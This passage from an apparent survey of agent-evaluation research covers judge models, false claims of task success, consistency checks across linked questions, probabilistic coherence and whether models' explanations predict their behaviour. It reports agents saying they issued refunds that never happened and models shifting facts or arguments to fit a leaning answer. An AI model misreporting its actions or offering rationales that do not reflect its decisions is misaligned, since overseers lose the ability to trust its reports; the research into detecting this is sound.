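People caught 74.5% of the flaws, more than most of the models, but they graded an easier selection of grade-school problems. They were close to chance on solutions with a deleted step, which suggests that some of these "flaws" are a matter of taste, since a teacher may accept a solution that skips an obvious line. None of the four flaws is a contradiction, so a model's VAIR score doesn't measure how often it would notice two conflicting delivery dates.

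The experiment suggests hiding the decisions from a judge model that looks for contradictions. A solver already has this advantage, since it tests whether the premises are consistent without any information about whether anyone approved the return. The language model that extracts the premises might still be lenient if its input shows that every decision was correct.

### False claims of success

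Judges can also give too much weight to an agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the record shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent may write that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. Just under half of the failed airline and retail runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, ended with such a claim.

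Of five judge models used to distinguish these runs from real successes, the best scored 0.64 on the ranking measure used earlier for failure predictors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification didn't improve the best score. The judges rated agents that falsely claimed success as more likely to have finished than agents that admitted failure.

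A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method could flag one run in ten, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the classifier had learned the vocabulary of a particular service desk. Its score dropped to about 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail tasks, and half of its flags at that setting were false alarms. Such a classifier would probably not detect two contradictory dates in matter-of-fact sentences.

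Outcome grading catches every false success because all of these runs failed. These runs still show that judges can miss conflicts between what an agent claims and what its trace records, the kind of mismatch Cao and colleagues looked for in passing runs. A ledger allows a more direct check. If it contains the entry "the agent issued a refund", the checker looks for a successful refund call among the tool results. Advani also recommends comparing the trace with the environment when the stakes are high.

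The judges in this experiment are fairly old by now, and the most recent is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The VAIR results suggest newer models would do better, but those results came from short mathematics solutions, and agents' traces are much longer.

### Finding one step in a long trace

To report a contradiction usefully, a judge must identify the steps that produced it. Two benchmarks from 2025 made this kind of task measurable. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, and a judge gets full credit only if it names both the location and the type of error. In Who&When, which covers groups of agents, the judge must identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. TRAIL's traces are short by current standards, averaging 13.4 recorded operations according to *SearchAuditor* (2026).

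On longer traces, current methods usually fail to identify the step that decided a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces a method for finding this step that averages 34.11% accuracy over seven datasets. On one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, where traces average 119.7 steps, another method that divides the work among several agents found the step in only 2.32% of traces.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could locate the first mistake in a run. Its benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 runs in which people marked that mistake. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was (a kappa of 0.73), so the task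 is not hopelessly ambiguous.

Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate first mistakes, using 1,904 labelled traces. It was more accurate than the much larger judges on runs held back from training, and the ability carried over to scientific tasks that were not in its training data.

None of these scores measures how well judges find contradictions. In Traverse, a step counts as a mistake only if the agent's choice is wrong on the evidence available and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. The parcel run contains no such step, so a judge could find every mistake of this kind and still overlook the date the agent used when it refused the credit. Comparing two dates may well be easier than working out which of a hundred steps made a run fail, but these benchmarks can't show whether it is.

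### Extraction errors, false alarms and cost

A solver can find a contradiction only if every member of it is recorded correctly in the ledger. If a contradiction has $k$ members and the extractor records each one correctly with probability $e$, independently of the others, all of them reach the ledger with probability $e^k$. At 95% accuracy, both delivery dates reach the ledger in 90% of runs, but all five members of a five-event ring do so in only 77%.

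It is hard to decide how much the extractor should see. If it reads the existing ledger before each new step, it may "correct" 20 February to 3 March and erase the contradiction. If it reads each step in isolation, it may call the same thing a parcel at one step and an order at the next, so the solver won't connect the two entries. One compromise is to give the extractor a list of names for the objects in the case, but not the earlier claims about them.

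Agents also leave premises unstated. Suppose the agent had approved the return without mentioning a date, and had later refused the credit because delivery was on 20 February. The trace would contain only one delivery date, but the checker could still find the conflict by adding the approval and the 30-day rule to the ledger, since together they imply a delivery on or after 26 February. However, a shop may let agents accept late returns as a favour. If the agent approved this one for that reason, the inferred premise would be wrong and the checker would raise a false alarm.

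Extraction errors also cause false alarms. If each of 50 premises has a 1% chance of a mistranslation that conflicts with another entry, about 39% of consistent runs will produce an alarm. That is still far better than the dozen or so false alarms per run from having a judge model compare every pair, because the solver makes no mistakes when it compares entries.

If contradictions are uncommon, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most of a checker's flags wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passing runs contain a contradiction, and a checker finds 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It will flag 67 runs, and only about a quarter of them will contain a contradiction. Nobody knows how common contradictions are, so it is hard to say in advance whether the flags would be worth reading.

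Extraction takes most of the computing time. The computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues collected average 33 steps, and a judge call in Advani's experiment took about four seconds. One call per step would therefore take a little over two minutes per run, or about 37 hours for 1,000 runs unless the calls run in parallel. The solver should add little time for a few dozen entries about dates and simple rules. Showing the agent the ledger can reduce its accuracy. In DRIFT-BENCH, adding the ledger to the prompt without any repair lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b by two to three points compared with answering directly. An evaluator who builds the ledger after the run avoids this.

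People then have to review the flags, and the minimal subset saves them most of the work. In the parcel run, a reviewer needs to read only two dates, one background rule and the steps where the dates appear. If a judge model reports only that there is an inconsistency somewhere in the trace, the reviewer has to search the whole trace.

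## How can linked questions expose contradictions between separate answers?

An evaluator can avoid much of this extraction by questioning the agent directly. Suppose the evaluator copies the parcel run just after the agent refuses the credit and continues it in two separate sessions, asking in one when the parcel arrived and in the other how many days the customer has left to return a second item from it. If the agent answers "20 February" and "five days", the answers contradict each other, because the return period for a parcel that arrived on 20 February ended on 22 March. The evaluator can see this without knowing the true date or reading a rationale.

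Two questions are *linked* if the answer to one limits which answers to the other can be true. Asking each question in a separate session stops the model from copying its earlier answer. The evaluator then checks whether all the answers can be true together, which doesn't require an answer key.

A contradiction between separate sessions is weaker evidence about a single run than two conflicting dates in one trace. Separate sessions share no memory, so neither copy of the agent has contradicted an answer it could see. The evaluator learns only that the model has no settled answer.

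A model's separate answers can contradict each other even when it has all the facts. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files, each with a set of premises and five to eight linked questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. A solver then tested whether the premises and the answers could all be true together. Before any repair, only 56% of the answer sets passed. Sampling several answers to each question and keeping the most common one doesn't guarantee a consistent set, because each vote covers only one question, as it does for the court in the doctrinal paradox.

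### A question and its reverse

The simplest link is between a comparison and its reverse. The answers to "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the cities swapped can't both be yes, and they can both be no only if the areas are equal. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built 4,834 such pairs about 29 properties, including the release dates of films, the lengths of books and the latitudes of places. They chose fairly obscure items to make the questions hard, and used a judge model to discard pairs where the same answer to both questions was defensible.

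Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before it gave a yes or a no. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- At least 15 of its 20 answers were the same.
- Across all questions of that type, such as those asking which of two books is shorter, the share of yes answers was at least five points away from 50%.
- The pair leaned in the same direction as the other questions of its type.

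The paper states the first and third conditions in terms of accuracy, but if every answer is yes or no, an evaluator can check all three conditions without knowing any right answers. The second condition helps screen out random guessing. A model that answered by coin flip would meet the first condition in about 4% of pairs, but with up to 2,000 answers to each type of question, its share of yes answers would almost never differ from 50% by five percentage points or more.

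The table shows the results for seven models with many flagged pairs. The last two columns give the share of flagged pairs in which, according to a judge model, the cited facts or the line of argument changed between the two questions. In some pairs, both changed.

| Model | Pairs flagged | Facts changed | Argument changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 67% | 45% |
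| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.5% | 99% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 14% | 8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short budget for extended reasoning had the lowest rate, 0.04%, or two flagged pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven. All these models are old now, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

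The lowest score came partly from declining to answer. With the short budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With the largest budget, that fell to 6.5%, and its rate of flagged pairs rose to 0.25%. About 80% of those pairs involved a question on which the short-budget version had sometimes failed to commit. Admitting uncertainty is good behaviour and can prevent contradictions, but the test then shows little about what a model does when it has to decide.

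Ambiguous questions also make the low rates harder to interpret. One researcher, who didn't know the judge model's verdicts, checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and found about 2% of them ambiguous. Several models had a smaller share of pairs flagged than that, so ambiguity could in principle explain all their flagged pairs. It can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared places almost directly north and south or east and west of each other, which leaves less room for misreading. GPT-4o-mini still had 9.1% of these pairs flagged, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none.

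### Changed facts and changed arguments

Swapping two places in a question changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's argument. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. It correctly reasoned that the river lies at about 23 degrees north and the salt flat at about 24 degrees south. The same latitudes show that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

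In other pairs of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning changed its facts between answers. When comparing the release dates of two Indian films, it said *Taal* came out later in 25 of 25 attempts at one question, and *Puratchikkaaran* came out later in 23 of 25 attempts at the other. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it to fit its answer. When the researchers asked only for *Puratchikkaaran*'s date, the model gave years between 1987 and 2013, or said it didn't know when extended reasoning was off.

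Gemini 1.5 Pro even reversed a general rule to support contradictory answers. When asked whether one Californian postcode area lies west of another, it sometimes answered yes and claimed that postcode numbers rise from west to east. When asked the reverse question, it sometimes answered yes again and claimed that the numbers rise from east to west.

The parcel run differs from these pairs because both of its decisions were right. When a model gives the same answer to both questions in a reversed pair, one answer must be wrong, and a grader with a key to both questions would find it. Comparing the two answers also gives information about the right one. Someone who asked only whether the river is south of the salt flat would record 99% accuracy and a sound comparison of latitudes. The reverse question shows that the model often abandons that comparison when it leads to a yes.

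### Two explanations for the shifting facts

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards yes or no from the start and then construct an argument from facts that support that answer. They also raise an alternative explanation, that changing the wording affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer.

They give two main reasons to prefer the first account. First, among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the argument changed but the facts didn't in a median of 18% of those pairs, so differences in recall can't explain these cases. Second, they trained simple predictors on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, recorded before it began to reason. The best predictor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question, including types the predictor hadn't been trained on.

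Neither reason settles the matter for the larger group, the pairs in which only the facts changed (a median of 52%). An early lean towards yes could work by changing what the model recalls, so finding the lean doesn't rule out the second account. The *Puratchikkaaran* example fits both accounts. A model that doesn't know the film's date might produce a late year simply because the question asks whether the film came out "later". Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which causes which.

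*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a way to describe the behaviour without choosing between the accounts. It models a language model as a mixture of views, each with a probability, and each prompt calls up one view. Each view can be consistent in itself and still conflict with another. The paper therefore treats agreement across contexts as a measure of an answer's credibility. A date that changes with the wording is unreliable on either account. Which account is correct matters more when judging whether a written rationale can count as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

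### Probabilities as prices

Yes-or-no questions force a model to hide its uncertainty. Asking for probabilities avoids this and removes the need to guess how confident an agent was when it wrote "probably". Probabilities can contradict one another too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If the forecaster will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins.

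A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money in every possible outcome. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when those probabilities are *incoherent*, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all.

Paleka and colleagues used this idea in ten checks. One tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both A and B. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of the questions from prediction markets and 52% of those from news articles.

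Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replace separate checks with one calculation that covers everything coherence requires of a given set of forecasts. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $b_i$ be the amount staked on it, with a negative amount for a bet against it. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with total stakes of one unit:

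$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest such profit that any choice of stakes can achieve. Because profit is linear in the stakes, this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

In one example, a model forecast the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. The probability of a return between −1 and 1 should therefore have been 0.7833, but the model answered 0.8167. A bettor can exploit the difference in three steps:

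1. Buy a third of a unit of each of the two narrow bets, for $(0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 \approx 0.2611$.
2. Sell a third of a unit of the wide bet, for $0.8167/3 \approx 0.2722$.
3. Wait for the result. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one narrow bet pays exactly what the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise, nobody pays anything.

The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 per unit staked in every case. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the forecasts coherent. Any other way of making them coherent would also have to move at least one probability by 0.0111 or more.

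The same calculation works for premises. If an agent gave each of the two delivery dates a probability of 0.8, a bettor could sell it half a unit of a bet on each date and collect 0.80. Since at most one date can be right, the bettor would owe at most 0.50. The guaranteed profit of 0.30 is the difference between 0.8 and 0.5, the highest probability an agent can consistently give to both of two contradictory premises.

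### A large spread in coherence

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 pairs of a stock and a date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, for a total of 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. A forecaster that ignored the questions and answered 50% to all 14 would have a value of 0.25, so the worst model was close to that. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

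Coherence therefore separated the models more clearly than Brier scores did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the difference in Brier scores. Part of this contrast arises because daily stock returns are so hard to predict. If they followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact chances would still score about 0.20. With so little room for skill, the models' Brier scores were bound to be close together. The spread might be different on questions where knowledge helps more.

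The two rankings were nevertheless very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order. That gives some support to using coherence as a stand-in for accuracy when results aren't available. Andrews and Sarkar could apply their test to returns two, five and ten years away, which nobody can grade yet. Paleka and colleagues found a less uniform relationship. On prediction-market questions, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores was 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities but only 0.14 for the check on "A or B". On news questions, the correlation for the check on opposites was negative. Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so a correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more coherent would make it more accurate.

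Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of questions, and averaging repeated answers helped only modestly. Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, raising its incoherence up to tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a mention of that morning's coffee made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

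When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the incoherence nearly disappeared. This is a good reason to ask them in separate sessions, but an agent that can see all its earlier forecasts in one run may be far more coherent than these results suggest.

### Rules and values

Linked questions are especially useful for moral judgments, which often have no agreed answer key. The conflicting answers about the remorseful employee came from such a test in *Incoherent by Design?*, for which researchers wrote nine prompts for each of four dilemmas. Each set of nine had three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical schools, which judge an act by duties, consequences or the character of the person acting. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered all 36 prompts. The researchers translated the answers into logic, partly with Gemini, then compared each model's three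 answers to the same dilemma within each school.

The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The 78% is seven of nine pairs, all about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who asks for her late husband. Across all dilemmas, schools and models, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In one answer about the mother, Llama wrote that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and considering the long-term effects. A person could accept both, but the researchers treated them as a mismatch because the first describes a basis for the decision and the second imposes an obligation. Their example about a library budget is stronger, because spreading money across the smaller branches was a duty in one answer, while in another, favouring the busiest branches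 might be justified.

The prompts also differed by more than style. One described the lie to the mother as a violation of a universal duty. Another described telling her the truth as rigid rule-following that would harm a vulnerable person. Both then asked, "Is this morally correct?" The test therefore partly measures how easily an argument in the prompt changes the principles in the answer. That matters for an agent that decides on refunds, since customers will argue with it, but it is different from the agent contradicting itself when the same question is reworded.

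### Consistent but wrong answers

Like any consistency check, linked questions miss an error that a model makes consistently. A model that placed the salt flat at 24 degrees north, for example, would get both questions about the river wrong without contradicting itself. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are absurd, but nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

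Making a model's answers more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Salla and colleagues added a repair step in which the solver tested each new answer against the earlier ones and the model revised any that conflicted. The share of consistent sets rose from 56% to 94%, but accuracy on individual questions changed only slightly. Because the procedure tends to keep earlier answers, an early mistake that doesn't conflict with the premises can remain while the model changes later answers to fit it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to pass particular consistency checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on others.

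A model can also pass without committing to an answer. If it answers 50% to everything, its probabilities for opposite statements always add up to 100%, and in Salla and colleagues' test, an answer of "unknown" can't contradict any other answer. They confirmed that their models hadn't exploited this by checking that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%. Any developer who trained a model on such a test would need a similar safeguard.

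The result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator links. In Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding events can raise the incoherence but never lower it, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Even with the same number of questions, sets in which some probabilities had to equal the sum of others produced more incoherence than sets with looser connections. Asking whether Argentina lies entirely south of the equator could expose the mistake about the salt flat's location, but only if the evaluator thought to ask. Questions about when the parcel arrived won't reveal that the agent gives two different dates for the payment.

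## How can one test whether reasoning supports later decisions?

Linked questions check whether an agent's answers fit together. An evaluator can also work out what the reasons behind one decision imply for other cases. Suppose the parcel also contained a kettle. On 28 March, after the agent has approved the return of the first item and refused the late-delivery credit for it, the customer asks to return the kettle, exchange it, receive the credit for it, and have the shop match a competitor's lower price. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, exchanges within 60 and price matches within 28. It pays the credit only if the parcel arrived after 5 March.

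The table shows the decisions of someone who knows these rules but has to take the delivery date from one of the agent's two rationales.

| Request on 28 March | Right decision | Reasoning from 3 March (25 days ago) | Reasoning from 20 February (36 days ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Exchange within 60 days | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Late-delivery credit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
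| Price match within 28 days | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

A rationale *supports* later decisions if someone who reasons from its premises would make them correctly. We can measure support as the share of later cases that this person gets right. Both dates led to the right first decision about the kettle, but reasoning from 3 March leads to the right answer in all four later cases, for a score of 1, while reasoning from 20 February does so in only two, for a score of 0.5.

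Reasoning can support right decisions and still be false. The false date of 1 March would also lead to four right decisions, though a price-match period of 26 days would distinguish it from the true date. A support score therefore means little without the list of cases it is based on.

### What the premises imply and what the agent does

The agent might not decide as the table predicts. After writing 20 February, it might refuse to take back the kettle, or it might look up the carrier's record again and approve the return. An evaluator must therefore check separately whether the premises lead to right decisions and whether the agent decides as its premises imply. For a yes-or-no decision, the two checks have four possible combinations of results.

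| | The agent decides as its premises imply | The agent decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **The premises lead to the right decision** | Right decision, and the rationale was a good guide to it | Wrong decision, although the agent had written down what it needed |
| **The premises lead to the wrong decision** | Wrong decision that a reader could have predicted | Right decision that the written premises don't explain |

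Outcome grading gives full marks in the top left and bottom right corners, but the written reasons are reliable only in the top left. It gives no marks in the other two corners, which need different fixes. Correcting the date would help an agent that refused the return because it used 20 February, but not one that wrote 3 March, counted 25 days and refused anyway. If the second agent still accepts the 30-day rule, its refusal is a case of drift.

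To put this in numbers, take $m$ later cases. For case $j$, let $y_j$ be the right decision, $h_j$ the decision that the rationale implies and $o_j$ the decision that the agent makes. Then

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 1[h_j = y_j] \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 1[h_j = o_j]$$

and the agent's accuracy is the share of cases with $o_j = y_j$. When there are only two options, the agent is right exactly when both indicators are 1 or both are 0.

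Two agents could both write 20 February. If one relies on that date in all four cases, its precision is 1 and its accuracy is 0.5. If the other checks the carrier's record each time without saying so, its accuracy is 1 and its precision is 0.5. Support is 0.5 for both. The second agent would get a perfect score if only outcomes were graded, although its written reason predicts only half of its decisions.

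Measuring support requires the right decisions, but measuring precision doesn't. That is probably one reason why researchers have mostly studied precision.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

The method comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions, known as counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. Researchers had long judged explanations by whether they help people predict a system, but Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first to do this with free-form prose and new inputs.

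In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and seldom eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's other answers.

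The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models read the explanation and write related questions, ten for each explanation in the main experiment.
3. People judge which answer the explanation implies for each related question. They may use common sense, and they mark the question as *unsimulatable* if the explanation implies nothing.
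4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what people inferred.

Precision is the share of matches among the questions that people could infer an answer to. A second measure, *generality*, describes how varied those questions are. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". If $\alpha(x', x'')$ is the similarity of two related questions, then

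$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(x', x'')\right]$$

where the average runs over pairs of different questions that people could infer an answer to.

On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Writing the reasoning before the answer was not clearly better than explaining the answer afterwards. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects explanations that don't match the model's behaviour.

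People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Asking a judge model whether a rationale looks sound is therefore risky, because a convincing rationale can still be a poor guide to the next decision.

Both models are old, so these percentages describe few models in use today. A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret on its own, because a reader might predict many of the answers without seeing an explanation.

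### Comparing readers with and without the explanation

Later studies therefore ask for each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Each related question described another case that differed in at most two features, and there were 7,000 pairs in all. Five other models predicted the answers. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

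$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanations deliver. A rise from 80% to 86%, for instance, is a gain of 30%, because it covers 6 of the 20 points available. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the predictors instead read the models' reasoning traces, which are closer to an agent's situation than explanations written for users.

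Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One came from a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle fits only the first decision, and a reader can see that without knowing which choice is right.

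However, each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' self-explanations, notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence. The result on the dilemma is less likely to be due to chance, because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on it.

People gained much less than the predictor models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is roughly 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but the much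 larger rise in confidence seems more important. Part of that rise may come from seeing each question a second time.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In one case, the explanation mentioned a national programme of free school lunches, and the volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. But in another, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred too much from it about police officers.

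Hong and Roth also used judge models as predictors. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and a stronger one about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately. The difference between the judges still matters for test design because a strong reader can often predict the answer without help, which makes the same rationale look less useful.

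### Rationales and highlighted evidence

Reasons for an agent's answer can also come from *feature attribution*, not only from the agent's own prose. Feature attribution methods alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes to identify the sentences or words that most influenced an answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) turned such results into plain statements ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences...") and compared them with models' own explanations.

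The experiment tested three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| What the predictor received | Gain in exact matches |
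|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential sentence, reworded by a language model | 2 points |
| The most influential word or words | −1 to 1 point |

The large difference between reasoning written before and after the answer conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result. The tasks and models differ, so the cause is unclear. The smoother, reworded sentences were much less useful than the plain template.

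Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning carried over to predicting other models. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of its benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task. This is a problem for studies of faithfulness, which aim to learn about one model in particular, but it is useful for measuring support, because a rationale that gives the true delivery date ought to help a reader predict any agent that decides correctly.

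Some explanations may also reveal the answer to the follow-up question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning included the point that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. A reader needs almost no inference to predict that the model won't give a date.

### Training models to give better explanations

Developers can reward a model for writing explanations that help readers predict its behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in two settings. In one, they planted a cue in the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and a predictor had to judge from the model's reasoning whether its answer would change without the cue. In the other, a language model wrote more varied related questions.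 The predictor's score rose by 35 points with planted cues and by only 2 points with the varied questions. The two scores are calculated differently, but the gap is large. Models apparently learn to admit the influence of a known kind of cue much more easily than they learn to write reasons that apply to new cases.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a less encouraging result. An investigator model searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts at one prompt, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a small function that produces random numbers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

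Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour, using the investigator's findings as examples. Five predictor models read a conversation, with or without the explanation, and judged whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Before training, the explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers attribute this drop in accuracy to confident, specific claims in the explanations that were often wrong.

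They suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Deciding whether a patient has heart disease from a short list of features is simpler than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation. That seems plausible, and agents' traces are usually closer to the long conversation. Strong predictors also had less to gain, since they could already infer a lot from the conversation, but that would explain a small benefit better than actual harm.

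Training the same models to answer only yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better. Both improved substantially and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. They didn't seem to rely on special access to their own workings, because a model trained on data about another model predicted that other model's behaviour equally well. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent would do may therefore learn more by asking specific questions than by asking for its reasons in general.

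### Moving reasoning from one decision to another

To test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its later decisions, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what the agent does next. Showing that the reasoning helps a reader predict the decisions isn't enough, because it might do so only because both depend on the same information.

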